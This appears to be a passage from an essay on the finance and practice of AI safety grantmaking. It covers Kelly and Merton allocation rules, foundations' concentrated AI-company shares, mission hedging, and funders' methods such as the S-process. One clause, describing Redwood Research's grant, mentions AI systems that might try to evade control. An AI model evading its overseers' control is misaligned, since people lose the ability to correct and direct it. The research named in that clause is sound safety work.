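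A reserve would be useful if funders got what Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm, a period just before AGI in which funders know that it is coming. Their model's score rose by 36% when funders could spend 10% of their money during a six-month warning, and by 56% when they could spend 20% during a year-long one. To their surprise, the prospect of an alarm also raised the best spending rate before it, so that prospect doesn't justify spending less now. Funders would also need a plan, since six months is long enough to buy computing power for existing teams but hardly enough to build a new laboratory.

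In their model, saving for the long run only occasionally makes sense. The chance of success has to be low now but likely to rise steeply once the funder has saved enough, other risks have to be small, and influence must either stay affordable or not matter much. A small funder working on a hard problem might meet these conditions if it expects to have several decades.

A reserve also protects grantees from losing promised funding, as some did when FTX collapsed. A funder should keep the next year or two of promised payments in cash or short-term bonds.

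### What share of an endowment belongs in stocks

The Merton rule gives the best share of the remaining money to hold in stocks, and at η = 1 this is the Kelly share. Suppose stocks return 5% a year more than safe bonds, with a volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) of 20%. The share is then 0.05/0.2², or 125%, at η = 1 and 62.5% at η = 2.

| Asset, with an expected return 5% above safe bonds | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
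|---|---|---|---|
| Broad stock market, 20% volatility | 250% | 125% | 62.5% |
| One company, 50% volatility | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| One company, 100% volatility | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

The right share to invest falls with the square of volatility, so a company two and a half times as volatile as the market should get less than a sixth of the share the market would. A donor who keeps everything in a company with 50% volatility is betting five times the Kelly amount. After five years, that donor will have 28% more on average than someone who held safe bonds, but the median donor will have 31% less. At η = 1, holding only that company is right if its shares are expected to beat safe bonds by 25% a year.

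Large American foundations commonly hold around 70% of their money in public and private companies and 10% in cash and bonds, with the rest in other assets. On these figures, that mix would suit an η somewhat under 2. The risks of crashes and borrowing are good reasons to hold less than 125% in companies.

### Fortunes in AI companies

One of the largest pools of money that might pay for AI safety research is held almost entirely in one AI company. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, had assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, of which $140.2 billion was equity in OpenAI and $26.8 billion was rights to more of its shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It is now the largest American charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167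 Billion* (2026), which cites a New York Times story. Its stated priorities include disease research as well as the harms of AI.

The OpenAI Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of its $167 billion in assets. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Those commitments are a large increase, but still only 0.6% of the assets. A foundation can't turn shares in a private company into grants at will, and one that only recently became rich needs time to hire staff. It might also keep its stake to retain influence over OpenAI, which the share formula doesn't count. Purely as an investment, though, the stake is far too concentrated for any η near 1.

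Anthropic's charitable money is also in its own shares. The company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). About half the employees take part in a donation program in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge, in some cases three for one. The seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

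In *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) estimated the value of the pledge by Anthropic's founders at nearly $80 billion in late October. Less than a month later, it was worth $112 billion at the offering price. The pledge isn't legally binding, and the founders haven't decided who will receive the money. Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days, and the founders can't sell for up to a year. No one knows how much of the money will go to AI safety.

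The price has swung widely since. It fell to a low of $75.61 on November 24 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026) and was at $112.71 eight days later (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic share price | Value of the Public Benefit Fund's shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 18 (offering price) | $83.00 | $70 billion |
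| November 19 (first close) | $97.17 | $82 billion |
| November 24 (low) | $75.61 | $64 billion |
| December 2 (morning) | $112.71 | $95 billion |

The fund gained $31 billion in eight days and could as easily have lost that much, which is about 30 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in the whole year. The fund is even more exposed to rises in Anthropic's value, because the company's board may add another 2% of the company to it each time the value rises by half above a baseline. If that baseline is $83, as Canelakes reports, citing TechCrunch, a rise to $124.50 could take the fund from $70 billion to about $148 billion.

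The wider AI sector fell sharply that autumn. Between October 6 and November 20, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value and the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, lost 17.9% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Individual companies also moved against the sector. On November 23 the Nasdaq jumped about 6% while Anthropic fell 1.4%, and two days later Anthropic rose while the makers of AI hardware fell (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). A donor can get rid of such company-specific risk by diversifying.

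Donors who can sell should sell much of a holding concentrated in one company, or give it away soon. A grant paid in cash is no longer exposed to the share price, so the case for spending quickly is stronger when the alternative is to keep everything in that company. Donors who can't sell yet should be slow to promise fixed sums. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) found that nonprofits weren't counting on immediate gifts. One director said effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

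A foundation that owns no AI shares should still account for those held by its field's other donors. Suppose it has $100 million, and its field also expects gifts worth $300 million from people whose wealth is in a single AI company. At η = 1 and 50% volatility, the field should have 20% of its $400 million, or $80 million, in that company. The expected gifts already put $300 million there, so the foundation should hold none of the shares and keep more of its money in safe assets than it otherwise would. Those assets will matter most if the expected gifts shrink.

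### Mission hedging

In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), the economist Brigitte Roth Tran proposed that a foundation might instead buy more shares in the companies it opposes, a strategy she called mission hedging. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer could buy tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the shares go up and the foundation has more money when it needs more.

In Roth Tran's model, a foundation invests, and then a shock changes both the returns and the amount of harm. The foundation spends what it has to reduce that harm. Moving a little money from asset k to asset j changes expected utility in proportion to

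(average value of a dollar) × (average return of j − average return of k) + covariance(value of a dollar, return of j − return of k)

The covariance is positive if j does better than k when an extra dollar does more good. Roth Tran splits it into a part that comes from the whole market and a part specific to the company, such as tobacco profits that rise with smoking while the economy stays the same. A mission hedger wants the company-specific part, which an ordinary investor diversifies away.

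The hedge works only if a dollar does more good when the harm is greater. This is true of an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed percentage of smokers to quit, because it helps more people when more people smoke. The basic model also assumes that buying the shares doesn't increase the harm. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that the hedge is "a specific strategy for specific foundations".

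Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with fast AI progress and one with slow. AI shares gain 50% in the fast future and lose 50% in the slow one, so their average return is zero, the same as cash. A foundation with $100 million and logarithmic returns to its spending would normally hold none. But if a dollar of AI safety research is twice as valuable in the fast future at any given level of spending, the foundation should put 67% of its money in AI shares, which would leave it with $133 million in the fast future and $67 million in the slow one.

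The same arithmetic can also favor betting against AI shares. They might boom because companies have AI well under control and are using it to speed up economic growth, in which case safety research is less urgent than usual. Or an accident might frighten investors and make safety research more valuable just as the shares collapse. If a dollar is twice as valuable in the future where AI shares fall, the foundation should bet 67% of its money against them. Nobody knows whether a dollar is more likely to be worth more to safety research when AI shares rise or when they fall, and this is the most serious doubt about mission hedging for AI.

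The events of 2026 give the hedge little support. Coefficient Giving sped up its grants that year because it thought transformative AI was closer, yet Nvidia's shares lost almost half their value in six weeks. Share prices also depend on interest rates, competition and what investors already expected, so AI companies can lose value even as AI becomes more dangerous. If AI advances quickly, the foundation may also have too little time to sell its shares and spend the proceeds, in which case the money would do no good.

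Other donors further weaken the case for holding AI shares as a hedge. In the earlier example of two futures, where a dollar is twice as valuable in the fast one, if donors with AI fortunes will give $300 million in the fast future but only $100 million in the slow one, the foundation's best holding of AI shares drops from 67% to zero. Those donors already provide the hedge, so the foundation does more good by making sure there is money if AI shares fall.

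## How do AI safety grantmakers size their grants?

Coefficient Giving will probably provide more than half of the money that specialist funders give to AI safety in 2026. It expects to commit over $1 billion, nearly three times its 2025 figure. Rough estimates from public information put all other specialist funders together at about $150 million in 2025 and $800 million in 2026, though these totals include some money twice because funders also give to one another.

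| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Average grant in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | $1.8 million |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million | Unknown |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | None |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million | Unknown |
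| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation | $10 million | $20 million | $370,000 |
| Manifund, an online funding platform | $6 million | $6 million | $26,000 |

The figures for 2026 are partly guesswork. Longview's, for example, is double the amount it moved in the first half of the year. The table's $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 comes from its public list of grants. Coefficient Giving itself reports $351 million, probably because the two totals are based on different definitions of AI safety work.

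Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, about a third of it to AI safety. It says over $200 million of the overall total came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its policy of dividing money among worldviews affects how much AI safety gets, but it uses other methods to choose and size the grants.

### Hits-based giving and the funding bar

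Coefficient Giving chooses grants mainly by expected value. In 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it described its approach as "hits-based giving" and said it would fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. For example, it would value equally a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths and a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

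Open Philanthropy supported the argument with historical cases, such as Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill, where one success could have made up for many failures. It also argued that philanthropists can take such risks more easily than governments or companies, because they don't have to satisfy voters or make a profit. It compared its giving to venture capital, where a few investments earn most of the returns.

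This approach led Open Philanthropy to give up some common safeguards. It didn't require strong evidence or expert agreement, and it accepted some risk of conflicts of interest and of listening mainly to people who shared its views. It reasoned that if a few projects do most of the good, excluding ideas from trusted friends could mean missing one of those projects. It tried to limit these risks by disclosing relationships and looking for opposing arguments. The risks have grown with its budget, because a mistaken belief shared by its staff and advisers can now affect how most of the field's money is spent.

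Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a later version of the 2016 article, keeps the example of the 500 deaths but is more cautious. It says that "our models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic" and that failed bets can have real costs, so uncertainty can be a practical reason to choose a safer grant. The same concern led Smith and Winkler to correct high estimates, but Coefficient Giving doesn't say how large a correction it makes.

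Coefficient Giving makes a grant only if the expected return clears its funding bar. If a $5 million program has a 5% chance of success, success must be worth at least as much as $100 million of grants that just clear the bar. The bar can also determine the size of a grant. Suppose an organization already has $2 million and its next dollar would do three times as much good as the bar requires. With logarithmic returns, a funder should bring the organization's budget to $6 million, where the next dollar just clears the bar. If returns diminish faster, with η = 2, the funder should stop at about $3.5 million.

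The funder's wealth affects this calculation only by changing the funding bar, whereas a Kelly bettor sets each stake as a share of the bankroll.

Coefficient Giving says it can't calculate expected value precisely. Its staff often consider how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its goals and how much harm it could do if it were badly misguided. They look for projects where even partial success would be valuable and the worst plausible result is acceptable. This adds a rough limit on the risk of ruin to the expected-value rule, but the limit has no stated probability.

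### How Coefficient Giving approves large grants

At Coefficient Giving, one grantmaker first investigates the project and writes a recommendation that sets out the case for it and any doubts. The grantmaker can also shape the project, for instance by suggesting a larger budget or looking for someone to found a new organization. Senior leaders formally approve grants but often defer to the staff who know the field best. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

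Funders can approve large grants quickly. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, 12 days after first speaking with him. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

The $160 million for Resolution is 16% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade it. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, more than twice what it received from Coefficient Giving in the previous four years.

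Epoch AI is almost certain to produce useful data, and Redwood's experiments can give results within months. Resolution's grant is the largest of the three and also the most speculative, since its founders say that all their bets could fail. But its $160 million may be a modest share of what Coefficient Giving's donors have left to give. If they have $10 billion left, it is 1.6%.

### The S-process

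The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses an algorithm to help determine the size of its grants. The fund mainly advises Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype and gives most of his philanthropic money to work on advanced AI. Its method, the S-process, works like this:

1. An organization applies. To guarantee that the fund will consider it, it must first win a speculation grant, a small grant that the fund can make quickly.
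2. Evaluators, called recommenders, draw a curve for each applicant they assess. The curve shows how much good the next dollar would do as the grant grows.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
5. In a simulation, the recommenders take turns giving a small sum to the applicant whose next dollar they value most, taking into account what the others have already given.
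6. The funder reviews the result and makes final adjustments.

Suppose a recommender has $600,000 to give to two applicants, X and Y. The first dollar to X would do 10 units of good, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $1 million. For Y, the line starts at 6 units and reaches zero at $600,000. X gets the first $400,000, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 6. The recommender splits the remaining $200,000 equally, so X ends up with $500,000 and Y with $100,000. The next dollar would then do 5 units of good at either one.

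This allocation follows the expected-value rule with diminishing returns, since moving money between X and Y would not raise the total. The earlier formula gave every approach some money, but with straight lines an applicant can get nothing, as would happen here to one whose line started below 5 units.

The curve's shape can distort the size of a grant, though. Suppose an organization can use $200,000 well, with each dollar doing 10 units of good. If a recommender draws a straight line from 10 units to zero at $200,000, the organization will get only $100,000 when the cutoff is 5 units. If it convinces the recommender that it could use $400,000, it will get the $200,000 it needs. Straight lines were the default in 2021, which gave applicants a reason to ask for more than they needed, though recommenders could bend the lines.

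Each recommender in effect directs a separate budget, so an applicant can get a large grant if just one recommender is enthusiastic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants from a round with twelve recommenders and a simulated one that used the average of their curves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about alignment, was due to get $1.6 million. Three recommenders accounted for 97% of that, and the simulated one contributed nothing. FAR AI, a safety research group, was due to get $919,000, nearly three quarters of it from the simulated recommender. The simulated recommender may have allocated less to the institute because others were funding it, but the contrast suggests that the process can fund both controversial and widely liked projects.

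The fund had expected to distribute $10 million to $20 million in that round but recommended $34.3 million. A funder that uses a quality bar would do the same if it found more good projects than it expected.

In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund also simulated how the process would distribute another $15 million. More than 50 recipients would have received money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received the most, about $1.2 million, or 8% of the total. The process spreads money this widely because the value of each additional dollar to an applicant falls as its grant grows.

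The results depend on curves that recommenders draw in very little time. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that recommenders in the latest round had over 200 applications and were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the work. That would be about nine minutes per application if they looked at each one. Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, often spent much longer and still thought the process was breaking down.

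Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the same basic method, lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise. Funders can rank projects directly or defer to evaluators they trust (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $2 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the other $50,000 alone. This solves part of the coordination problem described earlier, where twenty small donors all gave to the same neglected approach. Habryka expected $15 million to $25 million in grants from the first round, with recommendations due in October 2026.

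### Budgets that grow with success

Some grantmaking budgets grow after good grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses what it calls "impact futures" to adjust the individual budgets of the people who make its speculation grants. Lightcone Commons does something similar for people who make grants between rounds. If someone gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it at least that much, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into that person's budget. Habryka also encourages funders to raise the budgets of people whose grants turn out to be highly valuable.

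If successful grants earn only a refund, the Kelly rule gives a stake of zero, because the funder can lose the grant but can't make a profit. A bonus can change that. Suppose 80% of a funder's grants earn a refund plus a bonus of half the grant, and the other 20% earn nothing. The Kelly stake is then 0.8 − 0.2/0.5, or 40% of the budget.

But people who used this formula would maximize their own future budgets. They would do best by choosing projects that later evaluators are sure to like, which would discourage the unusual bets the arrangement is meant to encourage. The funder's total wealth also doesn't grow when it moves money to successful grantmakers, so one person's gain can be another's loss, as with the early grants to Dutch scientists.

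### Small grants and calls for proposals

Manifund gives individual experts, known as regrantors, budgets to spend at their own discretion. It reports that 22 regrantors have made 331 grants totaling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 per grant. A few grants are much larger, such as $200,000 for the research group Forethought.

The Long-Term Future Fund has also made many small grants, often to individuals. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that it paid out 327 grants worth $12.2 million between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. It accepted 37% of all applications, or half of those it didn't reject at first glance.

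When the Long-Term Future Fund became uncertain about its future income, it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared its bar, according to a comment from the fund. This in effect raised the bar, whereas a Kelly bettor whose bankroll shrinks would instead cut every stake by the same proportion. The fund's response makes more sense for grants to individuals, since half a salary may not pay for half a project. But it was hard on applicants, one of whom reported waiting months without an answer.

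Calls for proposals work differently because the funder usually sets a topic and a budget first. Schmidt Sciences, which mostly supports academic research, made 27 AI safety grants in 2025. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropic partners, has over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes awards of more than $5 million to 11 grantees. If applications are better than expected, a funder with a fixed budget has to reject projects it would have funded in another year. A funder that instead supports any project above a set quality bar could fund them and spend less later.

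### What happened to past grants

Open Philanthropy asked its grantmakers to make forecasts about their grants, such as an 80% chance that it would want to renew one. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) reports that the grantmakers had made 2,850 forecasts across all causes by March 2022 and marked 743 of them as true or false.

Prieto measured their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a true prediction as 1 and a false one as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who always said 50%, about the share of predictions that came true, would score 0.25. The grantmakers scored 0.217, only somewhat better.

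Their probabilities were mostly about right on average. The clearest exception was predictions they thought were over 90% likely. Only slightly more than half of these came true, but there were just eight of them. They gave events they considered very unlikely an average probability of 6%, and 12% of those events happened.

They were less good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Prieto reports a score of 0.037 on this, out of a maximum of 0.25. Someone could get about the same score by sorting events into two equal groups, one in which 69% happen and one in which 31% do. If those were the chances of success for two rival approaches, the more promising one would get a little over twice as much money under the formula for logarithmic returns. Such forecasts are useful for choosing between grants, but not for making fine adjustments to grant sizes.

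The grantmakers spent only seconds or minutes on most forecasts and might have done better with more time. They usually scored their own predictions, and the ones scored by then weren't a random sample. More importantly, most of the predictions were about milestones such as hiring staff, so we can learn little from them about whether a grant reduced any danger.

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed 23 grants from two of the fund's rounds at least two years later.

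| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As good as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 17 grants that Sempere could judge, 11 met or exceeded expectations. That rate is high for a fund making speculative grants, but Sempere was mostly judging whether grantees had produced good work. For example, Sempere rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, better than expected because Miles's average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere noted that nobody knew whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. The review also relied mainly on quick internet searches, so some grantees seemed to have produced nothing when their work was unpublished or hard to find.

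Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove a program's value. Its main example is the $143,000 that four regrantors gave in 2023 to start Timaeus, an alignment research group. Timaeus was due to get another $276,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round and later merged with Resolution. The early money helped the group grow enough to attract a large grant. The later funding shows that another funder was convinced, but the research may still fail. A fair assessment would also count the cost of all the program's other grants.

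Nobody has a good estimate of how often hits-based giving succeeds. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Hurford proposed dividing the total successes of the ten largest foundations from 1975 to 2000 by their total spending. Hurford would have been mostly convinced that hits-based giving works if the result was about as good as giving cash to poor people, since many large foundations don't aim to do the most good possible. Hurford offered $1,500 for the work, later raised to $2,000, but the project ended in August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually started after 2000.

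Sizing grants is harder in AI safety because the benefits are so difficult to measure. A commenter on *Review of Past Grants*, a post about a $100,000 grant for a video game, warned donors not to expect anyone who funds work on the long-term future to match the rigor of GiveWell's analysis.

A newer approach is to forecast whether outsiders will use a project's work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, asked whether a named outside actor would take a costly, publicly documented action based on each project's work by the end of 2028. Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, could meet this criterion if a leading AI company or a government institute used its tools in an official evaluation. The post *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* acknowledges that the question suits some projects poorly, such as those that provide resources for the AI safety community. The question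 would also be a poor test of alignment theory, which could be correct and still have no users by 2028.

### Which rules these practices resemble

These funders don't mention the Kelly rule when they describe their methods. They mostly follow expected value but handle diminishing returns differently. Coefficient Giving compares grants with a bar, while the S-process is meant to make the next dollar equally valuable everywhere. The S-process also resembles dividing money among worldviews, because each recommender directs a separate budget. It doesn't settle which recommender is right, though Tallinn can give larger budgets to those he trusts.

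Letting individuals decide alone makes sense when a project's worst likely result is wasted money, because one well-informed supporter can fund a good idea that most people dislike. It is more dangerous when a project could do harm. Suppose ten people can each fund a project that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 5% chance of mistakenly thinking it is good. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Lightcone Commons has no way for one funder to block another's grant, but funders can require a review before their own grantmakers' decisions take effect.

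### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving calls staff time its main limit, and staff time is scarce across the whole field. By one rough estimate from March 2026, only 30 to 60 people in the world investigated and recommended AI safety grants as their main work. If they direct $1.8 billion this year, they will average $30 million to $60 million each. MATS, which Coefficient Giving funded early on, is now training Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises places for fellows to help a team that made more than $150 million in grants in 2025.

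The shortage of grantmakers' time favors large grants. Suppose a grantmaker can investigate 25 projects a year, whatever their size. The grants would total $1 million at $40,000 each and $100 million at $4 million each. If the grantmaker has plenty of money but little time, the small grants are worth making only if each dollar does at least 100 times as much good as a dollar in the large ones. This gives large funders a reason to leave most small grants to regrantors and specialized funds, even though some small projects might later grow into very good ones.

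It also limits how much better theory could improve the results. In the earlier example with three approaches, choosing the wrong η was equivalent to losing 5% to 14% of the budget. If transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, a good proposal that waits a year in a queue loses about 20% of its expected value. A funder in that position would gain more from another competent grantmaker than from a more precise formula.

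Some critics doubt that staff time is the limit on grantmaking. They point out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's part-time recommenders direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work, and that several well-known organizations could still use more money. Staff at Coefficient Giving reply that some of these organizations want a wider range of funders, and that others wouldn't use more money well enough to meet its standard for a grant. The only reason they give that involves a shortage of grantmakers is that some organizations are waiting for an investigation nobody has had time to do.

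Other funders are short of money too. In one 2021 S-process round, the recommenders had so few good options that each would have returned a substantial part of the money if given all of it to allocate. But by 2026, Mowshowitz would have been happy to direct far more than was available. Donors without staff can use other people's evaluations. Habryka estimates that a new funder on Lightcone Commons needs about 10 hours to decide which evaluators to trust, versus about 50 to choose projects directly.
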